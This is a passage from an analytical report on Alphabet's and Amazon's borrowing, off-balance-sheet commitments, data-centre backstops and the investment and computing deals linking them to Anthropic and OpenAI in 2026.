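| Debt as a share of operating cash flow | 29% | 54% | 71% |

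The September estimate adds the $28.7bn of new notes and subtracts $2.0bn of old ones due in 2026. By that estimate, Alphabet's debt equals about eight and a half months of operating cash flow, up from a low base of three and a half months at the end of 2025. The figures leave out leases and guarantees.

In the twelve months to June, Amazon raised $81.9bn of long-term debt and repaid $5.0bn. The net increase of $76.9bn equals 48% of its operating cash flow for the same period. The year before, it repaid more long-term debt than it raised.

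#### Interest

Alphabet's interest expense rose from $0.26bn in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.28bn in the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure excludes another $0.36bn of interest that Alphabet added to the cost of assets under construction. Total interest that quarter was $1.64bn, or 4% of operating income, up from about 1% a year earlier.

Interest on Alphabet's notes can't account for all of this increase. Even if every note sold before 2026 carried the highest coupon in its group, interest on the notes outstanding at the end of June would have been about $1.1bn a quarter. At least $0.5bn of the second quarter's interest must have come from something else.

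Legal claims are the most likely explanation. In July, a Swedish court awarded about $2.1bn plus accrued interest to PriceRunner, a price-comparison service, and Alphabet recognised the cost in the second quarter. If Alphabet counted some of the interest on that award as interest expense, the fivefold rise in that expense overstates what the new bonds cost.

A more realistic estimate uses the middle of each coupon range for the older notes. Alphabet would then pay about $3.9bn a year in interest on the notes it had at the end of June, and about $1.4bn more on the third-quarter notes if they also carried 4.8%. The total of $5.3bn is only about 3% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income.

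Amazon's interest payments, which look even lighter, understate the cost of its borrowing. It paid $1.71bn of interest on its debt in the twelve months to June 2026, barely more than the $1.67bn of the year before, despite all the borrowing in between. This figure excludes interest that Amazon added to the cost of assets. Dollar bonds usually pay interest every six months, so much of the debt raised early in 2026 had not yet required a payment.

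At 4.8%, the rate on Alphabet's dollar notes, Amazon would pay $3.2bn a year in interest on the $67.0bn. Added to the interest it was already paying, that makes about $5bn a year, or 4% to 5% of its operating income for the latest two quarters, annualized.

#### What lenders think

Credit-rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. At the end of 2025, S&P Global Ratings gave Alphabet AA+, its second-highest grade, and Amazon AA, one step lower. Moody's rated both lower, with Alphabet at Aa2 and Amazon at A1, its third- and fifth-highest grades. These were strong ratings, but they predate most of the borrowing.

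Bond prices react faster than ratings. Investors demand a higher yield from a company than from a government, and this premium rises when they start to worry. A higher premium lowers the prices of existing bonds, because their coupons are fixed.

Alphabet's notes showed little sign of such a fall by June. Their market value was $94.9bn, or $4.5bn below face value. Six months earlier, the discount had been $3.5bn on half as many notes. The discount probably comes mostly from notes sold in 2020, whose coupons of 0.80% to 2.25% are well below current rates. Investors seem to have valued the new notes at close to what they paid for them. But these prices also depend on government bond yields, so they are only a rough guide to the premium.

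#### How much more could Alphabet borrow?

If Alphabet's capital expenditure reached $300bn in 2027 and its operating cash flow stayed at $179.5bn, the gap would be $120.5bn. Borrowing all of that would raise its debt from September's estimate to about $248bn, or 1.4 times operating cash flow. At 4.8%, total interest would be about $11bn a year, roughly 7% of current operating income.

Alphabet could afford that for a year. If it did the same in 2028, its debt would be about twice its operating cash flow, and much higher depreciation would be reducing its operating income. The example uses a low estimate of operating cash flow, which has been growing, but it leaves out acquisitions, dividends and the tax on employees' shares. Alphabet spent more on these in the first half of 2026 than its free cash flow shortfalls have totaled so far.

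Alphabet also has some room for short-term borrowing. In June, it had about $10bn left in credit facilities with banks. It could borrow up to $25bn by selling commercial paper, which is debt that falls due within months, but it had sold none.

### Why borrow with $242.5bn in hand?

Alphabet had $162.5bn in June, excluding the $80.0bn of restricted SpaceX shares: $55.9bn in cash and equivalents, $99.5bn in bonds and similar securities, and $7.1bn in other shares.

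Even the $162.5bn came largely from raising money. If Alphabet had sold no notes or shares and taken out no other loans in the first half of 2026, but had made all the same payments, it would have had about $57bn left. That is less than the $63bn it needs to spend on capital expenditure in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its forecast. It also had other bills to pay, including the $5.2bn fine in July, which Rijo confirmed from the September accounts.

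Holding borrowed money in reserve currently costs Alphabet very little. It earned $2.8bn of interest in the first half of the year, or roughly 4% a year on its cash and bonds, and it pays 4.2% on average on the new notes. It can therefore borrow cheaply while investors are eager to lend and spend the money months later, instead of having to sell bonds in whatever market conditions exist when its bills are due.

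Holding borrowed cash costs Alphabet little only while short-term interest rates stay near the rate it pays on its notes. If short-term rates fell to 2%, holding each $100bn would cost about $2.2bn a year. Alphabet could redeem most of the notes early, but it would probably have to pay a premium if rates had fallen.

Alphabet says it expects to have enough money for at least the next twelve months and for the foreseeable future after that. The sources it lists are savings, operating cash flow and cash from "financing activities", so it is counting partly on lenders and shareholders to keep providing money.

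## Which obligations do free cash flow and reported debt leave out?

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised to buy $924.4bn of chips, servers, energy and other supplies, more than seven times its estimated debt. It had also signed $130.5bn of leases that had not begun, and had guaranteed up to $70.8bn of other companies' payments. Hardly any of this appeared on its balance sheet, because the suppliers and landlords had not yet delivered, or because Alphabet would pay only if another company defaulted.

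| Alphabet, $bn | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments and other contractual obligations | 332.4 | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Part of these due within a year | 138.0 | 200.7 | 213.4 |
| Leases signed but not started | 75.6 | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Data-centre backstops, signed | 28.4 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Further backstops, promised but not signed | 33.3 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
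| Guarantees for power equipment | 9.0 | 7.6 | 22.8 |

The March and June figures come from Alphabet's quarterly reports. The September figures come from Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026) and *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (2026). Rijo found the same totals for commitments and leases in the September filing.

### Purchase commitments

Alphabet usually pays for a purchase commitment after the supplier delivers. Until delivery, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. Payments for Alphabet's own servers count as capital expenditure, while payments for electricity, video rights and parts for the TPU systems it sells reduce operating cash flow. Both lower free cash flow, so nearly all of the $924.4bn in commitments will eventually do so.

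Many of Alphabet's energy contracts are "take-or-pay", which means that it must pay for a minimum amount of energy whether or not it uses it. These contracts run for three to 26 years, with the last ending in 2054, and Alphabet would owe a substantial fee for ending one early.

#### The $479bn jump

Alphabet's commitments rose by $478.6bn between March and June 2026. Of that increase, $62.7bn was due within a year and $415.9bn, or 87%, was due later.

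Most of the rise comes from long-term supply agreements, which Alphabet uses to reserve suppliers' future production of components for its data centres and for the systems it sells. At the end of 2025, the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its accounts listed $7.7bn of long-term commitments, all for content such as video. By June the equivalent figure was $707.0bn, and Alphabet attributed the "significant majority" of it to supply agreements.

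Alphabet probably signed these agreements because components are scarce. Microsoft has warned investors that it may have to make long-term commitments to get scarce supplies. Higher memory prices may also have contributed.

Alphabet's commitments rose by another $113.4bn between June and September, but a change in how the company counts them may explain part of the increase. In June, it counted only the minimum quantities and prices in contracts with variable terms. According to Sean, the September note uses the maximum limits in its long-term contracts. If so, the two totals aren't fully comparable, and new commitments came to less than $113.4bn.

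The June total of $811.0bn would cover only 2.7 years of capital expenditure at the $300bn a year that Alphabet plans to spend in 2027, and some of it is for inventory, energy and content. The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in 811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* therefore overstates how far ahead Alphabet has bought its data centres when it equates the total with about four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

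#### Amazon's smaller total

Amazon had $159.6bn of contracts to buy property and equipment at the end of September, according to Sean:

| Payment due | Amazon's contracts for property and equipment, $bn |
|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 14.0 |
| 2027 | 63.9 |
| 2028 | 25.2 |
| 2029 | 25.4 |
| 2030 | 28.9 |
| After 2030 | 2.2 |
| **Total** | **159.6** |

It had also committed $94.8bn to energy, digital content and software. Together these come to $254.4bn, little more than a quarter of Alphabet's total.

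The difference between the two companies is probably smaller than that, because Alphabet includes its open purchase orders, whereas Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. For the fourth quarter, Amazon had contracts for only $14.0bn of property and equipment, but its 2026 forecast implies about $48bn of capital expenditure. Most of the other $34bn is presumably cancellable orders and bills for equipment that has already arrived.

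Other companies use still other methods. Meta reported $454.5bn of commitments that it cannot cancel, while Microsoft published no total at all.

### Leases that have not started

When a company signs a lease on an unfinished data centre, it owes no rent until the landlord hands over the building. The company then records the right to use the building as an asset and the future rent as a liability, and pays the rent over the life of the lease.

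Alphabet's $130.5bn of future leases is more than five times the $24.3bn it still owed in June on leases that had already started. Most are for data centres and energy infrastructure. They will begin between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Amazon had $164.9bn of leases that had not started, according to Sean.

These totals cover many years of rent. If the average lease lasted 15 years, Alphabet would pay about $8.7bn a year once all the leases had begun, or 5% of its current operating cash flow. Amazon would pay about $11bn a year.

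#### Rent that free cash flow never includes

Some of this rent will never reduce free cash flow. Suppose a company rents a data centre for $1bn a year for 15 years, paying at the end of each year. It will pay $15bn in total, but at an interest rate of 4%, those payments are worth $11.1bn on the day the lease starts, so the company records a liability of $11.1bn.

A $1bn annual payment on an operating lease reduces free cash flow by the full $1bn. If the lease is instead a finance lease, only the interest, $0.44bn in the first year of this example, reduces free cash flow. The other $0.56bn repays principal, which free cash flow leaves out, so free cash flow that year is $0.56bn higher for the same payment.

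Alphabet classifies leases with certain specialised data-centre leasing companies as finance leases. As more of these leases begin, its published free cash flow will understate what it pays for computing, because free cash flow leaves out finance lease payments recorded as financing cash flows. The effect was small in the first half of 2026, when those payments came to $0.8bn.

In June, Alphabet also signed a short-term lease that starts in the third quarter and commits it to paying about $5.8bn. That is more than three times what it paid under all its operating leases in the first half of the year. American accounting rules let companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet, so this rent may never appear there as a lease liability.

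### How a backstop lets a developer borrow

Alphabet also helps other companies to build data centres by promising to cover their tenants' rent. A typical backstop works as follows:

1. A developer has land and a power connection, and a young AI company wants to rent the data centre that it plans to build.
2. The developer needs to borrow most of the construction cost. Lenders expect repayment from ten or more years of rent, but the tenant is losing money and has no credit rating. They refuse, or demand a very high interest rate.
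3. Alphabet promises to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't. In some deals it also covers the electricity bill.
4. Lenders can now rely on Alphabet's credit as well as the tenant's, so they lend.
5. The developer finishes the building and the tenant pays rent. Alphabet's maximum exposure falls with each payment, over a period of up to 15 years.

If the tenant defaults, Alphabet has to make the payments it guaranteed. It can take over the lease and either use the data centre or sublet it. Under certain conditions it can also end the backstop with a single termination payment, and may receive cash or shares from the other parties that offset part of the cost.

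#### TeraWulf and Fluidstack

Alphabet doesn't name the developers and tenants it supports, but some developers have announced their deals. In August 2025 TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that had begun to build data centres for AI, agreed to lease computing space at its Lake Mariner site in New York State to Fluidstack, which runs computing clusters for AI developers. The ten-year leases were worth about $6.7bn. Google agreed to cover about $3.2bn of Fluidstack's payments if Fluidstack failed to make them, and in return received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf.

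TeraWulf then borrowed $3.2bn in October 2025 by selling bonds secured on the project. The bonds pay 7.75% interest, or about $248m a year, and fall due in 2030. The leases bring in an average of $670m a year before running costs, which comfortably covers the interest. But the rent collected by 2030 won't be enough to repay the principal as well, so TeraWulf will probably have to refinance some of the debt.

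Google's backstop made it possible for TeraWulf, a small company, to borrow a large amount, but TeraWulf paid about three percentage points more than the average of 4.8% that Alphabet paid on the dollar notes it sold a few months later. The TeraWulf bonds therefore only partly support Sean's argument that backstops let developers borrow at rates based on Alphabet's credit. Google's promise covered less than half of the rent, and investors still took the risk that TeraWulf might finish the buildings late or over budget.

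If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google would owe rent up to the amount still covered. It would also likely lose money on its TeraWulf warrants, because the developer's shares would probably fall.

#### One agreement worth $15.3bn

Alphabet's signed backstops rose from $16.9bn at the end of 2025 to $48.0bn in September 2026. About half of that increase came from one deal in April, when Alphabet agreed to backstop about $15.3bn for a data-centre provider that it didn't name. This amount almost exactly matches the increase in Alphabet's total between March and June, and is over a third of the June total. The risk may therefore depend on a few tenants.

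Sean reports that $10.0bn of the $27.7bn that Alphabet had promised but not yet signed was for Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone in which Alphabet holds a minority stake. Crux AI is also a customer, and Rijo found that Google's revenue backlog includes a $16.8bn contract with it. If the venture failed, Alphabet could lose its investment and the contract revenue, and at the same time have to pay some of the venture's data-centre costs, which it plans to guarantee.

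#### What appears in the accounts

Alphabet accounts for its data-centre backstops as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. The balance sheet includes an estimate of what it would cost to settle them, based partly on the chance of default. In June this liability was $815m, or 1.9% of the $43.8bn maximum payment, which appears only in the notes.

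At the end of 2025 the liability was $69m, or 0.4% of the maximum. In June, Alphabet's estimated liability per guaranteed dollar was more than four times as high, possibly because the newer tenants are financially weaker or have longer leases. The estimate depends on assumptions that can't be checked against market prices, so it is weak evidence that the backstops will cost little.

Changes in the estimate go into "other income", alongside gains on shareholdings, so a large loss on backstops would reduce net income but not operating income.

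#### Guarantees for power equipment

Alphabet uses a separate set of guarantees to help energy companies order equipment that takes a long time to make. The equipment is for projects that will later supply Alphabet with power. If Alphabet has to pay under a guarantee, it may receive some of the equipment.

These guarantees tripled from $7.6bn in June to $22.8bn in September. The ones in place in June were due to expire by the end of September, so Alphabet must have renewed them or signed many new ones over the summer. Alphabet treated their value as immaterial in June and recorded no significant liability for them.

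### Why these sums are not debt

Alphabet's purchase commitments, future leases, backstops and power guarantees add up to $1.15tn, about nine times its estimated debt in September. That total is misleading because these obligations differ from debt and from one another.

A company that sells a bond must repay money it has already received. Under a purchase commitment, Alphabet has received nothing yet and will get servers or other supplies in exchange for its payment. Many of those purchases are also in its capital expenditure forecasts, so adding the commitments to debt and then subtracting future capital expenditure from future cash flow counts the same servers twice.

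Future leases are the obligation most like debt, and credit-rating agencies generally count lease liabilities as borrowing once a lease begins. The amount to count is less than the total rent because future payments are discounted. If Alphabet's $130.5bn of payments were spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 4%, they would be worth about $97bn when the leases started. Adding that to Alphabet's debt would give a total of about $224bn.

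Alphabet would pay the full $48.0bn of its backstops only if every tenant defaulted at once and no one ever rented the empty data centres. If a fifth of the guaranteed rent went unpaid and Alphabet recovered half of the cost by subletting, it would lose $4.8bn over several years.

That example assumes that someone still wants the buildings. A finished data centre might be useful to Google while it is short of computing capacity, but tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI falls. Alphabet would then have less use for the space and fewer companies to rent it to. It warns investors that it could end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

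### How far could spending be cut?

Alphabet's purchase commitments are a better guide to how quickly it could cut spending than to how much it owes. If it spends evenly through 2027, its plans imply capital expenditure of $288bn to $298bn between October 2026 and September 2027. The purchase commitments due in that period total $213.4bn, equal to nearly three quarters of that spending.

The match is only approximate. Some of the $213.4bn is for inventory, energy and content rather than capital expenditure, and Alphabet may be able to cancel some open orders. But in June it also owed suppliers $29.1bn for equipment they had already delivered. If these differences roughly offset each other, Alphabet could cut about $80bn from its plans for the year without breaking contracts.

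Even that wouldn't make Alphabet's free cash flow positive again without growth elsewhere. Capital expenditure of $213.4bn would still exceed operating cash flow over the latest twelve months by about $34bn, so operating cash flow would have to rise by 19%.

Alphabet has more freedom to cut spending in later years, but probably not enough to return to its 2025 level. If four fifths of the $707.0bn of long-term commitments in June were for supply agreements, most of which Alphabet expected to fulfil by the end of 2030, it would be paying suppliers about $126bn a year. Its total capital expenditure in 2025 was $91.4bn. Alphabet could sell some of the components in TPU systems or ask suppliers to accept later delivery, but suppliers that have built factories to meet these orders would want something in return.

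Stopping halfway would also waste money that Alphabet has already spent. Its unfinished buildings and unused equipment had cost $145.3bn by September, and most of them can't earn anything until Alphabet pays to complete them. Its take-or-pay energy contracts would continue even if it never installed the servers meant to use the power.

Amazon seems to have more room to cut capital expenditure. Its contracts for property and equipment in 2027 come to $63.9bn, or 29% of its $220bn budget for 2026. These contracts wouldn't prevent it from reducing capital expenditure from $220bn to $168bn, which its current operating cash flow would cover in full. But the orders that Amazon can cancel may include scarce components. If it cancelled them and demand then recovered, it could have to wait behind Alphabet and others that had reserved suppliers' production years ahead.

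## How does money move between the cloud providers and the AI labs?

Google and Amazon have invested about $31bn in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic has promised to pay them at least $231bn for computing by 2036. Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Critics call this circular financing, because a provider's investment can come back to it as cloud revenue. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 don't fit that description well, since its customers now pay it much more than it spends on computing. The description fit better in 2025, and it may still fit OpenAI.

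### Following $10bn through both sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud provider buys $10bn of new preferred shares in an AI lab, and the lab agrees to spend $10bn on the provider's computing over three years. The provider builds a data centre for the lab, with $4bn of buildings that last forty years and $6bn of servers that last six. Running it costs $1bn over the three years. New investors then buy shares in the lab at twice the price the provider paid. Ignoring tax, the accounts change as follows:

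| $bn | Provider: cash | Provider: free cash flow | Provider: profit | Lab: cash | Lab: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider buys shares in the lab | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Lab signs the computing contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider builds the data centre | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab pays for three years of computing | +10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Provider pays for electricity and staff | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
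| Provider charges depreciation | 0 | 0 | −3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| New investors double the share price | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−11** | **−1** | **+15.7** | **0** | **−10** |

The provider reports a $15.7bn profit but has $11bn less cash. Its free cash flow is only minus $1bn, because buying the shares doesn't count as capital expenditure. Signing the contract adds $10bn to the provider's backlog but doesn't change any figure in the table. At the end, the provider owns shares recorded at $20bn and a data centre whose servers are half worn out, while the lab has spent all the money and sold nothing.

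Now suppose that the lab's own customers pay it $17bn for what it does with the computing. It can pay the provider from that money and keep the original $10bn in the bank. The provider's accounts are identical in both cases, so only the lab's accounts can show whether the cloud revenue originally came from a real customer.

### Google and Anthropic

Google first invested $300m in Anthropic in April 2023. By July 2026 it had invested $13.3bn, Roytburg reported. Most of this came from one purchase of about $10.0bn of non-voting preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as cited in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

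Google has promised Anthropic up to $30bn more, according to Roytburg, but the filings clearly account for only $20bn of that. Zinner describes $20bn that Anthropic can request until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Anthropic had requested none of it by the end of June. Alphabet reports a $20.0bn commitment to an unnamed private company, also running through 2030 and dependent on milestones. This is almost certainly the same promise.

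The other $10bn is harder to account for. Google has an option to buy up to $10bn of shares alongside Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, but Zinner reports that using it would reduce the $20bn by the same amount. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30bn, but that figure may include the $10.0bn of shares Google has already bought. The $20bn figure is safer because both companies' filings support it.

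Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3bn for computing between April 2026 and July 2033, Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, which is called a true-up. The minimum averages about $16.5bn a year. Roytburg put the capacity at five gigawatts or more, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors.

Anthropic also plans to buy more TPU computing for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125bn to $150bn. Google is one of several suppliers, and the final price depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver and how Anthropic uses it. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

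### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon has invested $18bn in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The investment site inter.capital reports that, under a deal the companies announced in April 2026, Amazon would add $5bn immediately to the $8bn it had already invested, and up to $20bn more as Anthropic reached certain milestones.

Those sums come to $13bn before any milestone payment, so Amazon has probably made one $5bn payment since. Two other figures support this. Newsquawk reported that Amazon bought $10bn of Anthropic's preferred shares in the second quarter, and Zinner found that Amazon has promised up to $15bn more. Amazon will pay that in $5bn instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements.

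Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0bn on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, or about $11bn a year, again with a true-up. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

Amazon also holds $6.2bn of older, interest-free notes that should have converted into Anthropic shares. They didn't, because Amazon would then have owned more than the 12% of Anthropic its agreement allows. When the notes fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic for Claude or other services under their commercial agreements. Amazon has little reason to choose the deduction while the shares it would get by converting the notes are worth far more than $6.2bn.

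#### Large stakes without votes

Google and Amazon will together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have almost no say in running it. Anthropic expects Amazon to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after its listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). They will hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

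Amazon's projected 14.7% is above its 12% cap. Either investor can waive its own cap, which may explain the difference. Google's cap is 14.99%.

### Amazon and OpenAI

OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38bn of computing from AWS over seven years. In February 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would spend another $100bn over eight years, and that Amazon would invest up to $50bn in OpenAI. Amazon would invest $15bn first and the other $35bn once OpenAI met certain conditions.

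Amazon mentions only "multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments" from OpenAI and Anthropic in its second-quarter results, but its cash-flow statement is consistent with the announcement. It spent $15.4bn on acquisitions and private investments in the first quarter of 2026, about the size of the first payment to OpenAI. It spent another $24.4bn in the second quarter. About $14bn of that went to things other than Anthropic shares, and some of it may also have gone to OpenAI.

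| $bn | Invested so far | Further investment promised | Lab's computing commitment | Commitment divided by all investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | 13.3 | up to 20 | at least 121.3 | 3.6 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 18 | up to 15 | at least 110.0 | 3.3 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | probably 15 or more | up to 35 | about 138 | 2.8 |

Even if Google and Amazon pay everything they have promised, the labs will have to find most of the money for these contracts elsewhere, such as from customers, lenders or other shareholders.

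### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4bn a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026, $bn | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
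| Computing and infrastructure | about 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | about $1.40 | $2.10 | $1.70 |
| Operating income | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing costs rose by 77%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974m to a loss of $567m. The first-quarter figures are calculated from half-year totals.

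Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0bn, half of its computing bill, on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

The prospectus doesn't break down the short-term capacity by supplier. One likely supplier is SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which has agreed to provide up to $120.5bn of computing. Once an initial period ends in early 2027, either side can cancel those agreements with 90 days' notice.

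#### Positive free cash flow at the customer

Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026, while Amazon, one of its main suppliers, had a shortfall of $24.9bn. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's operating cash flow at $3.93bn and its capital expenditure at $482m, which leaves about $3.45bn in free cash flow.

Anthropic spends so little on equipment because it rents servers from cloud providers. The provider buys the servers upfront and the lab pays for them over several years, so the cash shortfall appears in the provider's accounts. In effect, Alphabet and Amazon do some of their borrowing on behalf of their customers. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, so this may change.

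#### The $895.4bn

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, plus some it signed in October, came to about $895.4bn, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sean calculated that minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up $276.2bn, or 31%, of that total. The Microsoft contract is the smallest of the three, at $44.9bn.

Anthropic could probably cancel some of the rest. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630bn and found that 70% by value couldn't be cancelled. Anthropic can also cancel any capacity in the Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

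Anthropic has $69.8bn of payments due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace ($67.8bn), so revenue would leave nothing for salaries unless it kept growing. But Anthropic had $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments, enough to make these payments without any revenue.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. In June, it had $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice.

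#### Anthropic's paper loss and its investors' paper gains

Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7bn in the first half of 2026 and $23.3bn in the third quarter, nearly all of it from accounting charges on convertible notes. If a lab owes $6bn on notes that investors can exchange for shares, and those shares become worth $60bn, the lab records a debt of $60bn and a loss of $54bn. It pays no cash for this loss, and the debt disappears when the notes turn into shares.

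An investor that holds the notes records a gain of $54bn. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the general rule, "The investor’s gain is the issuer’s charge." This holds for notes but generally not for shares, because a company records no loss when its own shares become more valuable. Most of Alphabet's gain on Anthropic came from shares, so Anthropic's income statement shows no matching charge for that part.

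The figures for the first half fit this distinction. Anthropic's losses beyond its operating loss came to about $80bn. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $55.7bn on debt securities that were almost certainly Anthropic notes, which would match 70% of those losses. Much of the rest could come from notes already converted into shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed an earlier gain partly to such a conversion. But Amazon's and Alphabet's combined paper gains on Anthropic in the half-year were far above $80bn, so most of Alphabet's gain and part of Amazon's had no matching loss at Anthropic.

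In the third quarter, Anthropic's charge no longer seems to match gains at Amazon and Alphabet. The charge was almost $23bn, but Amazon's profit showed no sign of a large gain, and Xinhua reported that Alphabet had a net loss of $8.7bn on its shareholdings.

Accounting rules probably explain this too. Changes in the notes' value don't affect Amazon's net income until the notes convert, while Anthropic appears to include those changes in its net income every quarter. If Amazon holds most of the notes, it should have recorded a gain of nearly $23bn in its statement of comprehensive income for the third quarter, even though its net income hardly changed.

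Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the first-half loss because the notes are in effect already shares. That is right as far as cash is concerned, since Anthropic would never have to pay $80bn to settle Amazon's $6.2bn, though the $6.2bn is still legally debt.

### How much of the backlog comes from AI labs?

At least a quarter of Google Cloud's backlog and about two fifths of AWS's probably come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither provider publishes a figure by customer, so this estimate compares the labs' commitments with each provider's total:

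| $bn | Google Cloud, June 2026 | AWS, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 513.9 | about 578 |
| Anthropic's minimum commitment | 121.3 | 110.0 |
| OpenAI's announced commitment | no figure | about 138 |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI together** | **24% or more** | **about 43%** |

The AWS backlog figure comes from Sean, who calculated Anthropic's share at 19%. OpenAI's share is less certain because it is based on announcements rather than a securities filing, and OpenAI has already used some of the capacity.

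The 24% figure for Anthropic's share of Google's backlog is a low estimate. Anthropic's planned TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031 could add as much as $150bn. If Google supplied all of them and already counted them in its backlog, Anthropic's share would be 53%, but this is an upper limit because other suppliers are involved. Zinner also mentions an earlier report that Anthropic had committed $200bn to Google over five years, which would be 39% of the backlog. It is unclear whether that figure covers the same contracts. A smaller error raises the 24%, because Anthropic's minimum commitment rose between June and November. A week before the amended prospectus, the minimum was $114.5bn, or 22% of the June backlog.

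Google will depend on Anthropic more after June 2028 than before. Alphabet expects about $260bn, just over half of its backlog, to become revenue by that date. Anthropic's minimum payments, if spread evenly, would supply about $33bn, or an eighth, of that revenue and about a third of the remaining backlog. Google will therefore have built and paid for much of the capacity before it finds out whether Anthropic can keep paying.

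#### A smaller share of today's revenue

The labs account for a much smaller share of current cloud revenue than of the backlog. Google Cloud and AWS together brought in $76.7bn in the third quarter. Anthropic's entire computing bill, including what it paid SpaceXAI and Microsoft, was $9.9bn. Even if all of that had gone to Google and Amazon, it would have been 13% of their cloud revenue. Google may have earned somewhat more from Anthropic if it sold TPU systems whose cost Anthropic will record later.

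The same method gives an upper limit on Anthropic's share of cloud revenue growth. Google Cloud's and AWS's combined quarterly revenue rose by about $28.5bn in a year. Anthropic would account for about a third of that increase if it had spent nothing on computing in 2025 and had bought all its computing from these two providers in 2026. Its true share must be well below that. OpenAI's payments to AWS would add to the AI labs' share, but the rest of the growth has to come from other customers.

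### Is the financing circular?

Roytburg describes a loop in which Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, Anthropic's valuation rises, and Google reports the rise as profit. Critics worry that the companies could produce impressive revenue and profits this way even if no one outside the loop wanted the product.

The investments and the computing contracts are connected. Google signed its investment agreement and its computing contract with Anthropic in March 2026, and Amazon signed both of its agreements in April. Amazon will release more money as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The connection is most direct at Broadcom, which designs chips and leases equipment to Anthropic. It offers $42bn of notes that pay Anthropic's rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

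In 2025, the money AI labs paid cloud providers came largely from investors. Zinner found that Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year were about twice its revenue of $1.2bn, so it needed money it had raised to pay its suppliers. Tully calculated that in the last quarter it still earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2bn and its computing bill was about $18.8bn, so customers paid it enough to cover the bill with more than $14bn left over. Google and Amazon invested about $20bn in Anthropic that year, slightly more than the bill, but Anthropic didn't need that money to pay for computing. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141bn in its history and still had $131bn. Google and Amazon supplied only about a fifth of the $141bn.

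#### Are the customers really outsiders?

This argument works only if Anthropic's revenue comes from outside the loop, but some of it comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all buy its models to use internally or in their products. Zinner doesn't say how much revenue this brings in.

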